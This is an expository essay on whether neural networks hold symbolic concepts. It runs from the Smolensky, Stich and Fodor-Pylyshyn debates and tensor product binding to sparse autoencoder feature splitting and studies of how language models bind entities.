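In a 1984 debate, Zenon Pylyshyn, a defender of the symbolic approach, suggested a way to find the pattern for a concept in a network. For example, subtracting the pattern for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee should leave the pattern for coffee.

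Smolensky used a crude set of features to derive a representation of coffee, subtracting the features of an empty cup from those of a cup with coffee. The cup with coffee activates units for a hot liquid, a brown liquid with a flat top, a brown liquid touching porcelain, a burnt odour and an upright container with a handle, among others. The empty cup is also an upright container with a handle, so the subtraction removes that feature. The remaining features describe coffee as it is in a cup, with a flat top and touching porcelain.

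One could just as well start with a can of coffee or a coffee tree. Smolensky did not list the features for these, so the table gives plausible ones and adds caffeine as a feature of all three.

| Feature left after the subtraction | Cup | Can | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains caffeine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown liquid with a flat top | 1 | 0 | 0 |
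| Brown liquid touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown granules | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Granules touching metal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Berries | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Berries attached to a branch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine of the angle between two patterns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine is 0.45 for the cup and the can, 0.29 for the can and the tree, and 0.26 for the cup and the tree. The three patterns are related, and there is no more reason to call one of them the pattern for coffee than either of the others.

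The word "coffee" is the same in the phrases "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", but in the network the context changes the pattern for coffee itself. The pattern for the cup with coffee splits into only two parts, roughly cup and coffee, with nothing that corresponds to "with". Some features, such as the liquid touching the porcelain, belong to neither part alone.

It helps to write the pattern for a container or plant *X* with coffee as

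$$v(X\text{ with coffee})=v(X)+c+i_X$$

where *c* is the same in every context and $i_X$ is whatever is specific to coffee in *X*. The subtraction leaves $c+i_X$. In the table, *c* is the caffeine unit and $i_X$ is everything else. If $i_X$ were always zero, the remainder would be the same each time, and coffee would have one fixed direction.

One could also average the three remainders, which gives a pattern with caffeine at full strength, the burnt odour at two thirds and the other features at one third. Its cosine with the cup, can and tree patterns is 0.80, 0.78 and 0.65, so it resembles each of them more than they resemble one another. A researcher who looked for a "coffee direction" this way would find one that works fairly well in all three contexts but is not exact in any of them, as 8c would lead us to expect.

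The example shows how context could change a concept's pattern, but not how much this happens in a trained network, because the result depends on the chosen features. In the image network that Klindt and his colleagues tested, the vector for an elephant with a pink ball was close to the sum of the separate vectors, so $i_X$ must have been small. But this is an easy case, because a ball stays much the same beside an elephant. Coffee changes more with context, from a drink in a cup to a fruit on a tree.

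### Whether symbols survive

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that Smolensky had understated the consequences of his proposal. Stich thought that if subsymbolic models proved more accurate across a wide range of tasks, we should conclude that mental symbols don't exist.

His model was caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists believed caused heat. The theory of caloric made good predictions for decades, but when physicists replaced it with the theory that heat is molecular motion, they concluded that the fluid had never existed. Replacing a theory doesn't always show that its objects don't exist. Ptolemy was wrong about how the planets move, but nobody thinks Copernicus showed that they are unreal. To tell the two kinds of case apart, Stich proposed looking for something in the new theory to identify with the old theory's objects. He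 admitted that this would be a judgment call, because there is no general rule for how similar the two must be.

On the traditional view, symbols are separate items that a system can add, remove and rearrange. If someone believes that a hippie touched a debutante and then learns that he didn't, a symbolic model adds a negation to the stored sentence. If someone learns what an echidna is, the model adds a new symbol. Retraining a network to give the new answers, by contrast, changes weights throughout it. Stich expected that usually no identifiable group of elements would stand for the belief before and after retraining, or would have come to refer to echidnas.

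Smolensky replied that the history of heat supports his own view. The caloric fluid disappeared, but the new theory vindicated and refined thermodynamics, the larger-scale science of heat. He accepted that symbols would no longer be hard and stable, but would become more abstract and arise from the interaction of smaller elements. The two men therefore disagreed less about what a network contains than about whether to keep calling part of it a symbol. One could compare symbols with temperature instead of caloric, because temperature survived the change of theory as a measure of molecular motion.

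Later findings favour Smolensky on one point. Arora and colleagues weakened an identifiable group of neurons in a language model that have something like the role of referring to Texas. This has little bearing on Stich's other example, the belief that Austin is the capital of Texas, because that belief is stored in the weights and the experiment did not locate it there.

Two other philosophers, Louise Antony and Joseph Levine, argued that Smolensky had to either implement symbolic theories or eliminate them. If the structure of concepts helps to explain what a network does, the network implements a symbolic program. If it doesn't, the symbolic theory gets only the inputs and outputs right, and its account of what happens in between is false. Smolensky replied that they had ignored approximate explanation. The coffee patterns differ, but they have similar effects because of what they share.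 In the table, a later unit that detects caffeine responds to all three patterns, while a unit that detects hot liquid responds only to the cup. "Coffee" therefore explains some of the network's behaviour well and some of it badly, which is a position between implementing symbolic theories and eliminating them.

Antony and Levine also pointed out that symbolic theories often use elements finer than conscious concepts. Phonologists, for example, build the parts of words out of smaller units of sound. Smolensky agreed, and treated the fineness of the elements and the kind of processing as independent:

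| Meaning of the elements | Symbol manipulation | Numerical processing in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Consciously used concepts | The symbolic paradigm | Local connectionism (hypothesis 9) |
| Something finer | Much of linguistics | The subsymbolic paradigm |

Fine-grained meanings alone therefore can't show that a system is subsymbolic.

### What early hidden units represented

When a designer chooses the features, concepts are unsurprisingly patterns over them, so a network that develops its own hidden units is a better test of 8b. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained such a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people. The network had to complete statements such as "Colin has aunt ...", in this case by turning on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

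The input was localist, with one unit for each of the 24 people and one for each of the 12 relationships, so it did not encode which people were similar. The 24 person units fed into only six hidden units, which had to represent each person as a pattern. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 true statements, going through them 1,500 times. In one run it got all four remaining statements right, and in another it got three.

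Several of the six units were easy to interpret from their weights. One mainly distinguished the English from the Italians, another represented a person's generation, and a third represented the branch of the family. The examples never mentioned these properties, but knowing them helps to predict a person's relatives. There are about 2.7 million ways to pick 12 people out of 24, so a unit that picks out the 12 members of one nationality is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

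The meanings of the units depended on the task. None of the six units represented a person's sex, a property that seems basic to us, because the network had no use for it there. The relationship already determined the sex of the person in the answer (an aunt is a woman), and none of the 12 relationships required the network to know the sex of the person in the question. One of the hidden units for relationships did represent the sex of the person in the answer.

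This result supports 8b if the concepts in question are people, because each person was a pattern over several units and each unit was part of the patterns for many people. Hypothesis 9 was also partly true of the units, since English has ordinary words for what some of them represented. Both can hold because "Italian" is finer-grained than "Sophia" but still an everyday concept, so a subconceptual unit isn't necessarily hard to interpret.

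The experiment may also have made the units look clearer than they would otherwise have been. Hinton reduced every weight by 0.2% after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. The network learned the examples in 573 passes without this reduction, and he continued for 1,500 passes with it. He also suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active, rather than arguing about whether it "really" means "old". A good set of units divides the people in ways that make the regularities of the domain easy to express.

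The generation unit had three levels of activity, with the intermediate level representing the middle generation. In 1995 Istvan Berkeley, Michael Dawson and their colleagues reported something similar in networks trained on logic problems. When they plotted a hidden unit's activity for every input, the values often fell into separate bands, and the inputs in each band shared identifiable properties. A unit that looks uninterpretable when one considers only what turns it on can therefore become interpretable when one examines each level separately. These bands are evidence against the idea that single hidden units have no meaning worth finding. They don't contradict 8b, since a unit with several bands can still take part in many patterns.

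### Learned directions as concepts

A direction in the space of activation vectors is a pattern over units. So when researchers find readable directions in a language model, and each unit contributes to many of them, the results fit 8b well.

The units themselves fit less well. Smolensky's units were finer than concepts, so a concept was a combination of many small features, as in composition. A polysemantic neuron is more like a piece of several unrelated concepts, as we would expect from superposition, and isn't finer than a concept. By 2012 Smolensky was describing his theory's units as meaningful only collectively, which suits such neurons better than the word "subconceptual" does.

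His article also anticipated, in outline, what a list of learned features would look like. Most networks are nearly linear in one respect, because each unit starts from a weighted sum and learning usually changes only the weights. Smolensky argued that patterns should therefore obey roughly the same kind of law as units, as if activity spread between units that each stood for a concept. A sparse autoencoder's latents, together with the connections that researchers trace between them, form a localist network of this kind, and hypothesis 9 is true of it by design. On Smolensky's view, it would approximately describe a network for which hypothesis 9 is false.

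### Feature splitting and absorption

If 8c is correct, such a description should remain incomplete, informal or imprecise however much work goes into it. Sparse autoencoders have persistent faults that look like this. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes how a latent for punctuation marks may split into separate latents for question marks, periods and commas. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), giving the autoencoder more capacity makes such splitting worse. In a related fault called absorption, the general latent remains but misses some cases. For instance, a latent for words that start with S might not respond to the word "short".

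A supporter of 8c could compare these faults with the coffee example. Perhaps the model has no general pattern for punctuation, only a family of related patterns for its different forms. A short list of latents would then average over the family, and a longer one would separate its members, but no list would give the general concept because the model has no pattern for it. On this reading, Leask and colleagues found no complete list of indivisible latents because the model has no exact parts at the level of concepts.

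The training objective offers a simpler explanation. The sparsity penalty rewards an autoencoder for merging features that occur together, as in the example of French legal text. Suppose a model has one direction for "starts with S" and another, at right angles to it, for the word "short". Because "short" always starts with S, its direction never occurs without the other. The autoencoder can therefore replace its latent for "short" with one halfway between the two directions and use it alone, without needing an extra latent. The only drawback is that the latent for "starts with S" now stays off for "short".

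The model in this example has a clean, general direction for "starts with S", and the gap appears only in the autoencoder. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a general proof from 2024 that absorption lowers the loss when a specific feature occurs only together with a general one. It also explains why absorption and splitting are so similar. After absorption, the general latent stands for "starts with S, but isn't one of the words with a latent of its own", which is another specific category. In real autoencoders, some pairs of latents violated the theory's predictions, and these tended to be hierarchical. In one such pair, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

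If the objective is responsible, changing it should help even if the model stays the same. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to the sparsity penalty, which treats each activation vector separately, so nothing encourages the autoencoder to use the same latent for the same concept every time. Adding a term that rewards consistency reduced both without making the reconstruction worse. Paulo and Belrose mention a benchmark in which two newer designs split features more often than the traditional ReLU version.

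These results strongly suggest that much of the splitting comes from the tool. Splitting on its own is poor evidence for 8c, since a model with exact concepts would produce it too. But a tidier list isn't good evidence against 8c either. An autoencoder trained with a reward for consistency may produce consistent latents even if the model's own patterns vary with context, just as averaging produced a single coffee direction from three different ones.

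### Reconstruction error

Autoencoders also fail to rebuild activation vectors exactly. What is left over might contain information that has no description in terms of concepts, but some of it would be there in any case. Suppose that an autoencoder has found exactly the right direction for a feature whose true strength is *s*. It chooses the strength *f* that minimizes

$$(s-f)^2+\lambda f$$

and the best choice is $f=s-\lambda/2$, or 0 if this is negative. With λ = 0.2, it represents a feature of strength 1 as 0.9 and ignores a feature of strength 0.05 completely. A TopK autoencoder avoids this particular error but makes another whenever more than *k* features are present. *C²R* notes that designs with learned thresholds achieve a better balance between accuracy and sparsity, so part of the error depends on the design.

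The test of 8c is whether the error can become very small while the latents keep meanings that people can state and the rules connecting them remain manageable. Zero error alone would not be enough, because a long enough list could contain a separate latent for every activation vector that ever occurred. That list would be complete and precise, but its latents would no longer correspond to concepts, and nobody could use it to understand the model. Nobody has yet met all three conditions for a whole language model.

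Hypothesis 8c is hard to refute because it concerns what is tractable. When two commentators argued that an exact conceptual description must exist in principle, Smolensky replied that the question was whether scientists could use such a description to build models, make predictions and explain behaviour. The hypothesis sets no time limit for finding a usable description, so a failure to find one in 2026 may mean only that researchers need more time.

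### Features that need more than one direction

Paulo and Belrose mention research suggesting that some features are irreducibly nonlinear. If so, autoencoders trained from different starting points might approximate the same feature with different linear directions.

Suppose that a model represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points on a circle, with day *k* at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

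An autoencoder might give each day of the week its own latent, but a list of seven separate features would not show that the days form a circle. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart on this circle, so their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.62. To find the day three days later, the model turns the vector by three sevenths of a full circle, or about 154 degrees. This rule is exact and works for every day, including those at the end of the week.

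So a feature that needs a plane contradicts the assumption that every concept has an independent direction, but it doesn't support 8c. A real model that worked exactly like this would be a small counterexample to 8c, since the rule is complete, formal and precise and concerns days of the week. A defender could reply that people don't consciously think of Tuesday as an angle. In his commentary on Smolensky's article, William Bechtel suggested that research on networks might lead scientists to revise their idea of what concepts are, and that 8c should apply only to symbolic theories as they stood, not to the revised ones. If interpretability researchers found an exact description in terms of circles and other unfamiliar features, 8c would be true only of everyday concepts, not of the new ones.

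Smolensky later accepted much more exactness at the symbolic level. In 2012 he showed that a network can compute certain functions on symbol structures in a single linear step. For these functions, the symbolic description gives the right output for every input. He still denied that the network follows a symbolic procedure, because the steps inside it involve only the activities of units. On this version of his view, an exact rule for a model's answers wouldn't be enough to refute him. Researchers would also have to show that the intermediate steps follow a rule about concepts. The Texas experiment is a test of this kind, because it changed an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin, and the answer changed accordingly. It supports a symbolic account of that step, though only an approximate one, which Smolensky had always allowed.

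## Binding, constituents and the superposition catastrophe

The experiment with Dallas and Texas changed one concept, but many thoughts depend on how several concepts go together. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same three words, so a layer that represented only the words would represent both sentences the same way. Connectionists use the term "binding" for the task of representing what goes with what. In the 1980s, critics of connectionism based one of their strongest arguments on this problem, and it has come back in research on language models.

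### Two dots in a square

Suppose a layer has ten units for the horizontal position of a dot and ten for the vertical position. Each dot turns on one unit in each group, so 20 units cover 100 positions. Hinton and colleagues pointed out that this scheme becomes ambiguous with two dots. Dots at (2, 3) and (7, 8) turn on units 2 and 7 in the horizontal group and units 3 and 8 in the vertical group. Dots at (2, 8) and (7, 3) turn on the same four units.

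The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of dots. If *k* dots share no coordinates, the pattern fits *k*! arrangements of *k* dots, which is 6 for three dots and 24 for four. Ten such dots turn on all 20 units, and that pattern fits 3,628,800 arrangements of ten dots.

Hinton and colleagues described a second aspect of the problem, which arises even with one dot at a time. Any weighted sum of these 20 units that picks out (2, 3) and (7, 8) must also pick out (2, 8) or (7, 3). For the same reason, no weighted sum of Thorpe's colour and shape units could pick out just black circles and white triangles.

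A conventional computer avoids both difficulties by making a record for each dot, storing the two coordinates in neighbouring memory cells to show that they belong together. A network with fixed units has no spare records to fill in, so Hinton and colleagues used conjunctive units, which respond to combinations. The extreme case is a grid with one unit for each position, which here requires 100 units. The large zones of coarse coding are also conjunctive, because each covers a range of horizontal and vertical positions together.

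### The superposition catastrophe

Frank Rosenblatt had described a smaller version in 1961. His imaginary visual system has four neurons. Two respond to shape, one to a triangle and one to a square, wherever it appears. The other two respond to position, one to any object in the upper half of the scene and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half responds when the "square" and "upper" neurons are both active. If a triangle appears above a square, all four neurons are active, so the output neuron responds even though the square is in the lower half.

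Von der Malsburg's 1995 review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*, used this example to explain what he had earlier named the superposition catastrophe. When several objects are present, their active neurons merge into a single set that no longer shows which neurons belong to which object. People can make the same kind of mistake when they see a scene too briefly.

The superposition catastrophe doesn't require superposition in the 2022 sense. Rosenblatt's layer has four features and four units, so a later unit can read each feature without interference. All four readings are correct, but they don't show which shape is where. A wider layer wouldn't help, because extra units for colour and size would only give the system more properties to assign to the two objects. In the 2022 toy model, by contrast, extra dimensions reduce interference.

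Overlapping patterns can also hide which items are present. In the six-unit version of Thorpe's code, for example, green and red together looked the same as green and black. Later writers often call this problem the "superposition catastrophe" too, and Jeffrey Bowers studied whether networks avoid it by developing dedicated units.

Von der Malsburg thought that conjunctive units could never be a complete solution, because there are far more combinations of features than neurons. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. He proposed that the brain binds features by timing instead. The neurons for "triangle" and "upper" fire together, and those for "square" and "lower" fire together a moment later. An output neuron that fires only when "square" and "upper" are active at the same instant therefore stays silent. Von der Malsburg (1999), in *The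 What and Why of Binding*, noted that others had mentioned the idea before he developed it fully in 1981.

Timing can bind any combination immediately, without new wiring, but the groups have to fire one after another, and only a few can do so in the fraction of a second in which people often react. Von der Malsburg therefore suggested that the brain might bind by timing in new situations and later build faster, dedicated circuits for combinations that prove useful. Conjunctive units were among his candidates for these circuits.

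### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made binding part of a more general objection. They argued that thoughts must have constituents, which are meaningful parts of a larger meaningful whole, as "Mary" is in the sentence "John loves Mary". On what they called the classical view, mental representations have such parts, and the parts and their arrangement cause what happens next.

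Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrated the difference with two machines that infer *A* from "*A* and *B*". The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "*P* and *Q*" appears on it, the machine writes *P*. The connectionist machine has a node labelled "*A* and *B*" connected to another labelled "*A*". The labels mean something to the designer, but the first node doesn't contain the second, and the machine would work the same way with any other labels.

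Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the observation that nobody who speaks English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from a phrase book could have such gaps, because one phrase can be memorized without the others. They called the absence of these gaps systematicity, and argued that thought is systematic too, so anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. We would expect this if the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, but there is no reason to expect it if each thought is a separate item.

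They extended the claim to animals without language. If an animal can learn to choose a picture of a square larger than a triangle, they expected it could also learn to choose one of a triangle larger than a square. They acknowledged that this was an empirical question and said only that they were prepared to bet on it.

The argument also assumes that words keep their meaning from one sentence to the next. "Kicked the bucket" shows that they don't always, but Fodor and Pylyshyn required only that a word make approximately the same contribution to each sentence it appears in. Smolensky's example, in which the pattern representing coffee changed with its container, is therefore not a clear counterexample.

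Spreading a representation over many units doesn't give it constituents. The pattern for a thought may involve a thousand neurons, none of which stands for a part of the thought. Microfeatures have meanings, but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that they aren't constituents. "Has a handle" may belong to the definition of a cup, but the concept of a cup doesn't contain it the way a sentence contains a word.

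They also considered giving each word a separate feature for each role. "John loves Mary" would then be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent loves and the patient is loved. This works for one belief at a time. But if someone also believes that Bill hates Sally, the features are John-agent, Bill-agent, loves, hates, Mary-patient and Sally-patient. As in the two-dot problem, the same set would also fit other combinations, such as John loving Sally and Bill hating Mary, or John hating Mary and Bill loving Sally.

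Giving each whole fact, such as "John loves Mary", its own feature would remove the ambiguity but require too many features. With 100 people and 10 verbs, there are 100,000 possible facts. Fodor and Pylyshyn estimated that a realistic version would need about as many features as a natural language has sentences. They accepted that a network could implement a classical system, but thought the classical theory would then be the theory of the mind.

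Smolensky replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument works only against what he called ultra-local networks, which use a single unit for a whole proposition such as "*A* and *B*". In a distributed code, he said, the pattern for the whole can contain patterns for its parts. This reply was incomplete at first, because they had already written that replacing each node with a cluster of units would change nothing in their example. That is true if the clusters have arbitrary patterns, so Smolensky needed a general rule for building the pattern of a whole from the patterns of its parts.

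Other critics thought that Fodor and Pylyshyn had misdescribed their opponents. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to many attempts by connectionists to represent structure in networks. One of these, Hinton's, comes close to the rule that Smolensky needed.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

As the two lovers show, the pattern for a whole can't simply be the sum of the patterns for its parts. Hinton and colleagues also rejected plain sums because they would confuse having a part with belonging to a type. In their scheme, the pattern for chimpanzees includes the pattern for apes in general, so containing a pattern already means belonging to a type. They proposed combining the identity of each part with its role to form a new pattern, such as one for John as agent, which need not contain the pattern for John. These new patterns are then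 added together to represent the whole.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, turned this idea into a general method, and said that the work began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He calls the thing that occupies a role its filler. If the filler has the pattern *f* and the role has the pattern *r*, their tensor product $f\otimes r$ contains every number in *f* multiplied by every number in *r*. A structure is the sum of these products:

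$$T=\sum_k f_k\otimes r_k$$

For a small example, let John be (1, 1), Mary (1, −1), the agent role (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). The two roles have length 1 and are at right angles. Leaving out the verb, which would need a third role, we can write "John loves Mary" on a grid of four units:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.4&0.2\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

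"Mary loves John" gives a different result, with 1.4 and 0.2 in the first row and 0.2 and −1.4 in the second. To find the agent, we take a weighted sum of each row, using the agent role as the weights. For "John loves Mary", the first row gives 1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1 and the second gives −0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1, so the answer is (1, 1), which is John. Using the patient role as the weights gives (1, −1), which is Mary. This step is called unbinding, and it is exact here because the roles are at right angles.

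If the agent and patient roles have length 1 but overlap by 0.3, unbinding the agent gives

$$Ta=\text{John}\,(a\cdot a)+\text{Mary}\,(p\cdot a)=\text{John}+0.3\,\text{Mary}$$

where *a* and *p* are the two roles. The result is (1.3, 0.7), which is still closer to John than to Mary, so a threshold could remove the error. It can also be removed exactly by reading with the weights $(a-0.3p)/0.91$, which give 1 for the agent role and 0 for the patient role. Weights like these exist as long as no role is a weighted sum of the others. Once there are more roles than role dimensions, some interference is unavoidable, and the roles are in superposition in the 2022 sense. Smolensky described this as graceful saturation, because a network of fixed size can represent larger and larger structures with a gradual loss of accuracy.

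Overlap between roles can also help the network generalize. The cosine between two products is the cosine between their fillers times the cosine between their roles. If the roles are at right angles, the products for John as agent and John as patient are too, so what later units learn about one doesn't carry over to the other. With an overlap of 0.3, some of it does. Hinton and colleagues had described the same conflict between avoiding interference and generalizing, using the example of apes and onions.

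If every filler and every role has its own unit, each product is a single active unit, such as the one for John as agent. This is the code that Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized, and it still confuses two beliefs. Adding the tensors for "John loves Mary" and "Bill hates Sally" gives

$$(\text{John}+\text{Bill})\otimes a+(\text{loves}+\text{hates})\otimes v+(\text{Mary}+\text{Sally})\otimes p$$

where *v* is the role of the verb. The same sum represents "John loves Sally" and "Bill hates Mary". Distributed patterns don't help, because the formula is the same for them.

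The method can solve this by treating each sentence as the filler of a further role. For "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally", we multiply the tensor for "John loves Mary" by a role for the effect and the tensor for "Bill hates Sally" by a role for the cause. The sum encodes both who loves whom and which fact explains the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised this last distinction as an extra difficulty for lists of features.

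The disadvantage is the number of units required. Fillers with *n* numbers and roles with *m* numbers need *nm* units. With fillers of 100 numbers and roles of 5, a simple sentence takes 500 units and a sentence made of sentences takes 2,500. Each further level multiplies the number by five, so six levels take more than 1.5 million. That is still far fewer units than having one for every sentence.

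The two-dot problem has the same solution. If we multiply the pattern for each dot's horizontal position by the pattern for its vertical position, the sum of the products for dots at (2, 3) and (7, 8) differs from the sum for dots at (2, 8) and (7, 3). With ten units for each coordinate, the products need 100 units, which form Hinton's grid again. Smolensky noted that nearly all earlier ways of representing structure in networks were special cases of his method.

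### Whether the constituents are causes

In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that tensor products don't have constituents in the way classical representations do. When someone writes "John loves Mary", the word "John" is on the page, and a machine can respond to it. In the network above, the activities are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.4, and John's pattern (1, 1) isn't among them. We can calculate the pattern from the activities, but the network may never do so. They concluded that such a constituent can't cause anything, and therefore can't explain systematicity as classical constituents do.

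The same four numbers can also be written as other sums of products, such as (1, 0) ⊗ (1.4, 0.2) plus (0, 1) ⊗ (−0.2, 1.4). The activities alone give no reason to prefer the sum that contains John and Mary. That sum could be the better description only if the later weights respond to its products.

Tim van Gelder answered that a whole can have structure without containing its parts. He distinguished concatenative codes, in which the parts appear inside the whole as words do in a sentence, from functional codes, in which reliable procedures build the whole and recover the parts. For example, a functional code can represent the pair (3, 1) as 2³ × 3¹ = 24 and the pair (1, 3) as 2¹ × 3³ = 54. Neither 3 nor 1 is a digit of 24, but factoring 24 recovers both in the right order.

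A network can also use this kind of structure without recovering the parts. Let *u* and *v* be the activities in one row of the four-unit grid, and let another layer calculate

$$u'=0.96u+0.28v, \qquad v'=0.28u-0.96v$$

for each row. This turns the pattern for "John loves Mary" into the pattern for "Mary loves John". It works for any two fillers, including ones the network has never represented before, because the weights depend only on the roles. The operation is sensitive to structure, although no unit or group of units ever has the pattern for John or Mary.

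Smolensky conceded more than van Gelder did. He accepted that the activities and weights of individual units cause the network's behavior, and held that symbolic constituents explain that behavior without causing it. He compared their role to that of Newton's laws in physics. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected Smolensky's solution.

Another objection was that tensor products make systematic thought possible but not inevitable. A designer could build a network that represents John as agent but never as patient. The classical theory has the same weakness, because a symbolic grammar could use one class of noun phrases for subjects and another for objects, which would leave its user with gaps that people do not have. Fodor and Pylyshyn cited evidence that children never go through a stage with such a grammar, but this finding concerns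 the particular grammar children have and does not follow from grammars having constituents. Both sides therefore need an extra assumption, such as that any filler can take any suitable role.

A network that could be systematic won't necessarily learn to be. In a localist input code, the unit for Mary as agent may never be active during training. Standard learning rules change a weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from, so the weights from this unit would never change, and the network wouldn't learn what to do when Mary is the agent. Phillips (2000) argued in *Constituent similarity and systematicity* that standard feedforward and recurrent networks with local codes of this kind can't support strong systematicity, which is roughly the ability to handle words in positions where they never occurred in training.

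Several connectionists built models to meet the challenge in Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 article, but according to *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), it was generally unclear whether the models succeeded. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Critique of Connectionism* (2023), von der Malsburg still described a logjam between researchers inspired by neuroscience and those inspired by digital computing. He thought the 1988 article had exposed weaknesses in the classical approach as well.

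### Relations that a list of features leaves out

Interpretability researchers often describe an activation vector as a sum of feature directions. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, pointed out that such a sum has no order. If a model adds a direction for a duck to a direction for a capybara, the result is the same whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the capybara on the duck.

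They surveyed ways in which a network could represent the difference. In matrix binding, one matrix changes the vector of whatever comes first and another changes the vector of whatever comes second:

$$r=Ax+By$$

If the matrices *A* and *B* differ enough, swapping *x* and *y* changes the result. Matrix binding can be seen as a compressed tensor product, because multiplying a filler by a fixed role and then mapping the product back to the original number of units is equivalent to applying one matrix to the filler. It therefore needs no extra units, but it causes more interference. For example, with 20 slots and five active features in each, 100 directions are active at once.

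With matrix binding, a sparse autoencoder would probably learn one latent for a duck on top and another for a duck underneath, with almost perpendicular directions. Wattenberg and Viégas call latents like these, which represent the same concept in different positions, echo features. The autoencoder's list of latents would not show that the two are related. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made the same complaint about John-agent and John-patient, which looked alike only because someone had put "John" in both labels. The matrices do relate the two duck directions, so a researcher who knew the matrices could group the echo features.

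Wattenberg and Viégas said it was an open question whether real networks behave like this. But they thought the design of transformers made it plausible, since attention applies matrices to information from one token and adds the result to another token's vector.

Their example of toxic language shows how echoes could mislead a researcher. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous word to the current word's vector, so that the vector may contain *v* if the current word is toxic and *Av* if the previous one was. A researcher who fits a probe to harmless function words might find *Av*, because it predicts that the text is toxic. But subtracting *Av* may do little to stop the model from writing toxic text if the next word it writes depends mainly on *v*. Several studies had found that the best direction for predicting a model's behaviour was not the best one for changing it, and echoes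 are one possible explanation. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a constituent causes the model's behaviour.

A list of features can also miss a relation if the model gives two things that belong together the same temporary tag, as a cloakroom gives the same number to a coat and its owner. The tag would have a direction, but a researcher looking for meaningful features might ignore it because it wouldn't correspond to any property of the text.

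### How language models bind entities

Language models can answer questions that require binding, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A transformer has an advantage over Rosenblatt's four neurons because it keeps a separate vector for each token. It can combine information about Pete and jam in the vector for "jam", and information about Ann and pie in the vector for "pie". These separate vectors resemble a computer's separate records, or von der Malsburg's separate moments.

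But to answer the question, the model has to bring the right information to the last token, where it predicts the next word. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), studies commonly find that language models use the order of entities, regardless of what those entities are. If a text describes fruits in boxes A, B and C, the model can find the fruit in box B by looking for the second fruit. Positions such as "first" and "second" work like roles that anything can fill.

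*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether order is enough and considered two other mechanisms. In a lexical mechanism, the model searches for the group that contains the word in the question. In a reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer. A transformer may need the reflexive mechanism because a token can't attend to later tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "Tim" can't contain any information about tea, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name that carries that information. It must instead obtain a pointer to Tim in an earlier step.

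To tell the mechanisms apart, they ran a model on two texts and replaced a vector in the first run with the corresponding vector from the second:

- "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

They replaced the last token's vector at a layer where the model had gathered the binding information but had not yet retrieved the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different answer in the first run:

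| Information the new vector brings | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| The answer is in the second group | Jam |
| The question is about Ann | Ale |
| The answer is pie | Pie |
| No information about binding | Tea |

"Pie" might also appear if the new vector already contained the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a further test to rule this out.

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In the smallest Gemma model, with 20 groups in the text, position alone determined the answer when the new vector referred to the first or last group. When it referred to a group in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated position.

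We would expect these near misses if neighbouring positions had overlapping role patterns. If the patterns for the tenth and eleventh groups overlapped strongly, reading out the tenth would also retrieve much of the eleventh, just as Mary's pattern also appeared when John's role overlapped with hers. The experiment doesn't show that the models use tensor products, because other ways of representing position could produce the same errors.

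Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple causal model, which predicted the language model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. Its positional part is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted, since it applies the same operation to any entity. But a classical program that looked up the tenth record wouldn't sometimes return the ninth, or switch to another method for records in the middle. The language model's systematicity is approximate and depends on the length of the list. Fodor could reply that people also make mistakes with long lists, and that these mistakes reflect limited memory, not the structure of thought.

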